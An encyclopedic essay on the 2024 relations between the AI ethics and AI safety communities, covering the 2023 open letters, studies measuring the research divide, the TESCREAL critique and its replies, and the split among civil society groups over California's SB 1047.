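# Relations between the AI ethics and AI safety communities in 2024

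## The two communities and how far apart they stood

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and want limits on the companies that build it. The AI ethics community deals mainly with problems in systems already in use, including discrimination, surveillance, the treatment of workers, and who is accountable when a system does harm. The AI safety community deals mainly with catastrophic harm from highly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. The two communities were already quarreling before 2024. That year, their members sometimes backed the same laws, but there was also a fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also published a paper that year tracing the pursuit of human-level AI to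 a bundle of ideologies they named TESCREAL.

### Origins, institutions and money

Ethics researchers built their field on evidence that automated systems reproduce old inequalities. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, was one of the field's founding studies and showed that commercial face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), also began in 2018. Its best-known organisations include the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Gebru founded DAIR in 2021, a year after she left Google, with grants from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

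The safety community began with concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine more intelligent than people might pursue goals its makers never intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) recast part of that worry as engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in the reward signal that trains it. Much of the money came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Its main grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Musk Foundation funded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, according to Fortune (2023). PC Gamer's *That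 Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* puts the foundation's 2021 gift to FLI at about €3.5 million, the largest from any listed donor.

Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnographic account from 2024, traces the field's growth to career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. Much of this activity took place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes that as both a freedom and a possible weakness.

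The two communities also explain failure differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that when a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers for the historical inequities that the system encodes and scales up. The labels alone don't make clear where the two fields divide. If "AI safety" meant preventing harm from AI, it would include all of AI ethics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this definition simple and appealing, but argue that it clashes with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

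Many of the civil society groups that lobby on AI belong to neither community. A trade union or a privacy organisation already works on an issue such as wages or data protection, and takes up the AI questions that affect it. Their sympathies vary too. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) warns readers against treating superintelligence as inevitable. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, joined FLI in an October 2023 open letter that proposed three US policies to address both current and future harms.

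### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. It combined the concerns of both communities, asking about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. It also called for outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm.

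The letter's first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the costs of large language models, the biases they absorb from training text, and readers' tendency to see a mind behind fluent output. The four rejected the letter. Their reply, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, accepted several of its recommendations, including watermarking, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and wrote that accountability lies with the builders of these systems, not with the "artifacts" (reproduced in Axbom, 2023). The summary on DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators for transparency,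 accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, where she said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege" that some people do not have.

The two sides' demands overlapped a good deal, but the four could not accept a description of AI that they thought flattered the companies selling it.

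The second document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (30 May 2023), is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place" and that governments should confront the threat to human existence while grappling with immediate risks. A day later, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the executives who signed believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to national governments.

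### Two standing complaints

The ethics community objects that talk of extinction, a danger it considers speculative, draws attention and money away from people AI already harms and delays justice for them. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, described how this might happen. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that the same image lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

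Safety researchers complain that a focus on present systems leaves society unprepared for stronger ones. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that existing governance plans "barely address autonomous systems" and that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They noted that climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront, and thought that decades could be too long for AI. They did not ask anyone to neglect present harms ("This is not a question of either/or"), and they wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use combined.

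Brauner and Chan, two organisers of the extinction statement, had already traced both kinds of harm to common causes in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Their example was an American health-care algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. Another cause is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. They proposed independent audits and public oversight of computing power to address both kinds of harm, but conceded that work on the two problems "sometimes differs". Shared causes therefore do not settle how to divide limited grant money and legislators' time between them.

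*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of existential risk diverts attention from present harms, and finds gaps between its steps. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment boom and the alarm about existential risk, in which case the alarm did not cause the boom. The paper does grant that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms.

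In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about AI catastrophe makes the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 American and British participants between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news items about AI catastrophe, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe items raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Throughout, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and rated those harms as more likely. One result in the second experiment suggested distraction, as readers of the catastrophe items rated the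 impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

This is decent evidence that frightening headlines don't crowd out readers' other worries. But the ethics community's complaint was largely about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also notes that the experiments did not test effects on funding, expertise or regulatory attention.

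### Measuring the research divide

Two studies have tried to measure the distance between the fields. Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve machine learning, language processing and specialist conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, and each author by combining the scores of their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field.

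Of those 4,564 authors, 1,233 had only safety keywords and 1,003 had only ethics keywords. The other 2,328, or 51%, had both, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they count collaborations with these mixed authors. The in-camp figure must include mixed authors, because it would be 100% without them. A joint paper counts toward the score of everyone who wrote it, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share one.

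Safety authors kept 73.5% of their collaborations within their own camp, and ethics authors kept 68.2%. For every 100 ties between safety authors, the first figure implies 36 cross-camp ties, and the second then implies 77 ties between ethics authors. In-camp ties therefore make up 177 of 213, or 83.1%, which matches the published overall figure exactly, with no sign of a third group. Roytburg and Miller most likely placed each mixed author in whichever camp their keywords favoured.

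If so, the 83.1% covers collaborations between people who lean the same way, many of whom have used the vocabulary of both fields. This is a weaker finding than the paper's text reports, which describes the collaborators as "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". The method also inflates the figure somewhat, because a joint paper brings its authors' scores closer together. The keywords are imprecise too, with "testing" and "explainability" counted as safety and "human-in-the-loop" as ethics. Much of the work classed as safety is ordinary reliability engineering unrelated to extinction.

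Roytburg and Miller's second headline result, that 5% of papers carry over 85% of the links between camps, needs more correction. Their detailed results are about authors, not papers, and show that the best-connected 5% are on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics. When they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody. Their test of distance also gave mixed results. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance, but only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs could.

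Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, through which much safety work circulates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, included them. (Kasirzadeh had signed the 2023 extinction statement.) They used the complete FAccT and AIES proceedings from 2018 onwards as the ethics literature and assembled a safety literature of similar size from peer-reviewed work and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Their coverage stops at July 2025. They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read 3,536 papers and score each from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and, separately, on how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 3 and 4 as high and 1 and 2 as low on each scale sorts the papers into four categories.

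| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Open confrontation was rare and came mostly from the ethics side, which produced 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Safety authors wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers. Both kinds of paper often addressed the question of whose values an AI system should follow.

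The 95.4% in the first row probably reflects mostly specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot detect a refusal. A paper on bias in hiring software that never mentions loss of control falls in the same category as one whose author scorns the subject. The category also includes papers that cite the other field in passing, as 34% of all safety papers and 21% of ethics papers did.

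The sizes of the small categories depend on the model's judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by scoring 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores when persuaded. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the later figures are not an independent check. Only 100 of the 272 papers came from those first classed as disengaged, and an error rate of 3% in that category would mean about a hundred misplaced papers, more than the whole bridging group.

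Together, the studies suggest that members of the two fields share more vocabulary than either camp's polemics would imply, but seldom discuss each other's arguments in print. Both studies pooled several years of data for their main figures on collaboration and engagement, so none of those figures describes 2024 alone. Neither study covered policy work, including the open letters, testimony and joint lobbying through which the two communities dealt with each other over legislation.

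## The TESCREAL critique and the replies to it

In "The TESCREAL bundle" (April 2024), Gebru and Torres argue that so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) because of seven overlapping ideologies with roots in eugenics. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Gebru and Torres say that people who hold these views founded and funded the AGI companies, and also issue many of the warnings that AGI could kill everyone.

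Torres had worked on AI safety as a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Gebru wanted to write about eugenic thinking in the pursuit of AGI. At a July 2023 Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two explained that TESCREAL began as shorthand because spelling out everyone's affiliations had made their draft unmanageable.

The TESCREAL paper appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Its editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue in *Introduction for the special issue* that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Metcalf told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that earlier reviewers had found papers in the issue too negative, or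 "too generalizing about people". He thought the reviewers were wrong, but critics soon objected that TESCREAL also generalized too much about people.

### From eugenics to AGI

Torres's 2023 essay, Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and an undated guide to the paper, Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describe the seven ideologies roughly as follows:

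- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- **Extropianism:** a libertarian transhumanism of the late 1980s and 1990s that expected intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit.
- **Singularitarianism:** self-improving AI will bring about a "Singularity", after which change outruns human understanding.
- **Cosmism:** in its modern form, the hope that posthuman and digital minds will spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
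- **Rationalism:** a community around the blog LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, that tries to improve human reasoning.
- **Effective altruism:** the movement that funds much AI safety work, which began with global poverty and later turned towards the far future.
- **Longtermism:** the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, or, in strong versions, outweigh nearly everything else.

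The historical argument starts with Francis Galton, who coined "eugenics" in 1883. First-wave eugenicists wanted the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer, and California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In its account, Gebru and Torres date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Julian Huxley, who connects the two waves, promoted transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists then developed versions of transhumanism, and rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism grew up among many of the same people.

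Bostrom is the paper's clearest example of that overlap. He took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Gebru and Torres argue that the prejudices of the first wave survive in these communities. They cite messages from a 1996 Extropian mailing list that ranked races by intelligence, and later support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and IQ they regard as scientific racism. They also cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system that took points away from people with an IQ of 100.

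The next step in the argument concerns the funding of AI companies. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, won Peter Thiel's backing after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Thiel, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist.

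On safety, Gebru and Torres charge that a company can present its pursuit of AGI as protecting humanity's future while, in words Jaiswal quotes, "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". They mention an interview in which Tegmark, asked about harms such as biometric surveillance, replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". They contrast this with the situation of Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

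Gebru and Torres want developers to stop building systems meant to do everything and instead build "well-defined, well-scoped systems", such as a tool that translates one language or detects one crop disease. Engineers normally test a product against a defined job, and AGI has none. Meta advertised its language model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

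This engineering argument does not depend on the history of eugenics. A tester can check a general model for particular failures, but no finite list of tests covers an open-ended set of uses. In their earlier paper *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the faults of face-analysis products because the products had a narrow, defined purpose, but that purpose had not stopped companies from selling them with those faults.

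### What the eugenics link proves

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which catalogues the two camps' accusations against each other, reports that some ethics researchers conclude that the seven TESCREAL ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of safety research.

An idea's origins alone can't support that conclusion. Galton also developed statistical correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination. Almost anybody's ideas can be traced to bad ancestors in enough steps. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own ideas back through the anti-globalisation activism of the 1990s and nineteenth-century romantic reactionaries to Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics.

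But Gebru and Torres also say that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive" in these communities now, which would matter whatever the ideas' origins. Their evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics, and it can show that prominent people expressed such views and kept their standing. Gebru and Torres did not survey the thousands of people who work on AI safety or give to effective altruist charities, so their evidence can't show how common the views are among them.

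The best-known item is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in the 1990s, which used a racial slur and called Black people less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email. Torres, who had found it, objects that Bostrom never withdrew the claim about intelligence.

A published passage is stronger evidence of continuity with eugenics. In an early paper on existential risk, Bostrom listed among the risks the possibility that less "intellectually talented" people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". He expected other developments to make the problem moot, but it was a standard worry of first-wave eugenicists.

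Transhumanists answer that they would leave enhancement to individual choice, whereas the old eugenicists relied on the state. Torres doubts that this difference would last and argues that "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. The history of eugenics is relevant to this policy dispute but doesn't settle it.

### One movement or overlapping circles

Torres's Truthdig essay defines a "TESCREAList" first as someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle" and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". A nurse who reads LessWrong and gives to malaria charities on effective altruist advice meets the second definition, but she doesn't meet the first unless she also hopes for something like a posthuman civilisation in space.

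One of the writer Ozy Brennan's main complaints in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (June 2024) is that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting the rest. Brennan says that effective altruists quite often worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists or extropians.

Gebru had conceded part of this at the 2023 Truthdig event, where she said that the "REAL" part of the acronym need not be transhumanist. She suggested that all seven ideologies share a wish to maximise some kind of utility. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but added that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. So neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism is required of every member.

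The seven ideologies still share a history. Torres compares them to towns that have sprawled into one another, leaving no clear borders. The comparison fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky well, but it is much less informative about a follower who joined through only one of the ideologies.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh objected before Gebru and Torres's paper came out. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), they accused Gebru and Torres of using a conspiracy framework that ties Silicon Valley's rich, universities and charities to a single toxic creed. Hughes and Sennesh shared some of the criticisms, especially of the billionaires, but argued that each philosophy also has a progressive wing, which the TESCREAL label hides, and that the left needs its own account of humanity's technological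 future.

Calling this a conspiracy theory goes too far. Gebru and Torres name people, organisations and grants that can be checked, and they say that many people working on AGI reject the ideologies or don't know how close they are to them. The complaint about transhumanism's progressive wing is stronger. Torres replied to it in May 2024, telling Hendrix that left-wing transhumanists had not contributed significantly to the TESCREAL movement and that it was the libertarian strain that had influenced the AGI race. Torres also saw "maybe something" in the criticism that the left lacks an equally compelling vision of the future. But if left-wing transhumanists fall outside the movement, TESCREAL names an influential faction of transhumanism, not the whole of it. Hughes and Sennesh were still disputing the acronym in November 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025).

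### Ideology and profit

Torres thinks the profit motive fully explains what most companies do, including fossil fuel companies, but told Hendrix that it explains half or less of what AI companies do. The best evidence for this concerns the AI companies' founders. Hassabis and Shane Legg had a history in these circles before they started DeepMind, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI. Most of the field considered AGI a fringe goal when these founders chose it.

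Profit explains the later scale of the race better than ideology does, because even a laboratory founded by believers needed profit-seeking investors to pay for its data centres. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and by 2023 Microsoft was reportedly investing $10 billion, more than 300 times as much. Torres accepts that Microsoft, Google and Amazon invested because they expected to make money.

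Torres went further and told Hendrix that AGI would almost certainly not be a topic of discussion today if these ideologies had never existed. The timeline in Globaia gives a reason to doubt this, since the 1955 proposal that launched AI research already aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities", more than thirty years before the Extropians organised. Researchers later retreated from such promises, so transhumanists may plausibly have kept the ambition alive while it was out of fashion. It is much harder to know whether anyone else would have revived it once language models started to work.

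### Builders and opponents of AGI

The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay would cause deaths. According to Torres, the two want the same future but disagree about the odds of surviving the attempt to reach it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

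Brennan partly agrees, and imagines a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats argue. The peasant would notice that both sides take voting and free speech for granted. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligent life should spread through space. Brennan thinks the concept is most useful for explaining these premises to outsiders.

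The TESCREAL label is much less useful for predicting what people will ask of a legislature. Torres told Hendrix that even the most extreme "doomers" want AGI as soon as it can be made safe. That may be true of Yudkowsky, but a lawmaker deciding whether to restrict a company this year needs to know who wants the restriction. In 2024, safety groups and AGI investors took opposite sides on SB 1047. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, according to Brennan. That position is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Andreessen's.

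### What longtermism would permit

Torres's case that the bundle is dangerous as well as odd depends mostly on longtermism. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If each counts as much as a living person, an action that raises the probability of this future by one in 10⁴⁰ is worth 10¹⁸ expected lives, over a hundred million times the present population. Torres asks what could be "off the table" for someone who accepts this calculation.

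Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers treat such arguments, which they call Pascal's mugging, as paradoxes to escape. People who devote their careers to AI risk generally think the danger is near and its probability substantial. Some leading figures put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 16–20% or more, according to Globaia. If the catastrophe killed everyone, even a 16% chance would mean about 1.3 billion expected deaths among people now alive, without counting anyone in the far future. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is over facts, chiefly how likely AI is to kill us.

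This is a strong reply, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. Torres quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He said that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who shared his view that near-term AGI is almost certain to bring doom might accept as many deaths while caring only about people alive today, but the reason Yudkowsky gave was the long-term future.

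Brennan also turns the argument about sacrifice against Torres, who had called in earlier essays for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and for an end to economic growth. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of children reached 15, while today 96% do. Brennan concludes that Torres's critique rests on a complete rejection of technological progress.

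That fits some of Torres's essays better than it fits the paper, whose authors ask for narrower systems. A month before Brennan's article, Torres told Hendrix that criticism is essential for realising whatever benefits AI might have. Brennan acknowledges that the article deals mostly with Torres, who has written more on the subject. Brennan does not address two of the paper's main claims, the eugenics argument and Gebru's point about testing.

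### Reception

The acronym was already spreading while the paper was still a draft, when Dave Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL*, in The Washington Spectator, explained it as a set of belief systems that challenge progressivism. Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, called it a compact intellectual history and worried about whose worldview AI systems would carry. Andreessen for a time described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. By June 2024, Brennan could point to endorsements in *Scientific American* and the *Financial Times*.

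Scholars have taken up different parts of the argument. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres and argues, as they do, that researchers should pursue specific goals instead of AGI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the historical argument about eugenics to the AI safety movement and draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the promised utopia for "humanity" leaves out Black and other marginalised people. In the reference-work entry *TESCREAL*, Torres now describes a single movement that dates from the early 1990s and gave rise to the AGI race.

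These works extend the thesis more than they test it. For instance, nobody has yet surveyed AGI researchers to find out how many hold most of the seven views. Such a survey would do more to settle whether the views form one movement or several than further analysis of Bostrom's writing.

### Public hostility in 2024

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 32 confrontational research papers, but the language was much harsher in interviews and magazines. In the May 2024 conversation with Hendrix, Torres called the TESCREAL vision "a kind of tyranny" that mostly white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley were trying to impose on everyone else. Metcalf called it an "anti-human ideology" and said, "It's so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong." Burrell declined to offer a rival utopia, saying that she and her colleagues were "not playing that game".

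Torres also told Hendrix that people who campaign against human extinction are, in the ordinary sense of the words, "pro-extinctionists". The accusation depends on defining humanity as *Homo sapiens* alone. Many longtermists also count our posthuman descendants, so by their definition *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction. Torres conceded that the accusation fails under this broader definition. It is fair to warn that these longtermists use a common word in an unusual way, but calling people "pro-extinctionists" when they fear that AI will kill their children is bound to cause offence.

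Brennan replied in kind a month later, accusing Torres of pretending that longtermists embrace arguments they actually try to refute, and of a "lack of intellectual honesty" about how anyone would enforce a moratorium on AI. Brennan also asked what would happen to premature babies in intensive care if humanity gave up trying to control nature.

Torres had received death threats and harassment. Brennan condemned these but denied that the movements' thinkers had encouraged them. In the Truthdig article *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres had described a fear that people who believe an AI apocalypse is approaching might hurt someone to prevent it.

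## Why ethics and civil society groups split over California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. When an Assembly committee heard the bill in June, only business interests registered opposition. Ethics and civil society groups split over whether to endorse the bill or ask for a rewrite, and several of the best known registered no position.

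### What the bill covered

The final version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power. A company that further trained a covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent over $10 million. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the main threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

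The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity".

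SB 1047 required developers to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down before they trained a covered model. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained, required annual independent audits of compliance from 2026, and barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers to the state. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups an alternative to the big technology companies' machines.

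Suppose a firm spends $200,000 on a hiring tool that rejects qualified older applicants. The tool falls far below the bill's cost and computing thresholds, so the firm would have no duties under the bill. Another company spends $200 million training a general model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and testing shows that the model can give precise, otherwise unavailable instructions for attacking a power grid. The company would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it carelessly released the model and an attack followed, its first fine could reach 10% of the computing cost, or $20 million.

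Size is only part of the reason the bill wouldn't cover the hiring tool. Even if an employer screened applicants with the $200 million model, any resulting discrimination wouldn't count as a critical harm. Existing discrimination law would still apply, because the bill's duties were in addition to other laws.

### A wider coalition than the safety community

Three groups jointly sponsored the bill from the start. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. The others were Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group.

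By June, 39 organisations had registered support with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Most were start-ups or safety groups such as Redwood Research. The exceptions included the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the state network of the progressive group Indivisible, and the Latino Community Foundation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, and the local group Oakland Privacy registered as "support if amended".

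The coalition grew over the summer. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors listed more unions, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the California Federation of Labor Unions, as well as the National Organization for Women (NOW) and ParentsTogether. They also cited over 7,000 signatures on a petition by Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. An article excerpted on NOW's page *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill* reports that NOW and SAG-AFTRA had each written to Newsom in support of the bill.

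Many of these newcomers cared more about corporate power than about losing control of AI. ParentsTogether Action (2024) told Newsom that parents were always "playing catch up" with threats such as social media, and that the bill was a rare chance to act early. Accountable Tech (2024) complained about deepfakes, election disinformation and the companies' "empty pledges". SB 1047 would have done little about ordinary deepfakes, which don't cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Accountable Tech's argument for the bill makes more sense as a case for ending reliance on voluntary commitments.

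Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California Action, told Lovely in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) that the bill was about "Who decides?" She said the people currently setting AI safety standards could "fit in a minivan". Olle, Wiener and Encode Justice's founder, Sneha Revanur, all told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes than on extinction.

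The case for whistleblower protection also came from both communities. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* links it to Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and fears human extinction, and to the Google employees who spoke out in 2021 after the leaders of the company's Ethical AI team lost their jobs.

The June register doesn't list the AI Now Institute, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League (which Buolamwini founded), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) or TechEquity. Many groups never file a position with a committee, so their absence is not evidence that they opposed the bill. The committee's analysis even quoted TechEquity's principles to argue for regulation, including the principle that developers should have to demonstrate that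 their tools do no harm.

### EFF's objections

EFF (2024) set out its objections on 26 March in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its official position was "support if amended", but it asked Wiener to refocus the bill on CalCompute, which would have meant dropping most of the safety rules.

EFF made the familiar complaint that a focus on catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". Wiener could not have met this objection without writing a different bill. But his colleagues also acted on present harms that session. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. SB 1047 evidently did not stop the legislature from passing them, though it is unclear what else legislators might have done with the time they spent on it.

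The letter's complaints about drafting had more effect. The March text counted a model's "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as a reportable incident without defining the phrase. The final text dropped it and required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. EFF had also asked who would decide which other threats were of "comparable severity", and by what measure. The final bill kept that clause without specifying either.

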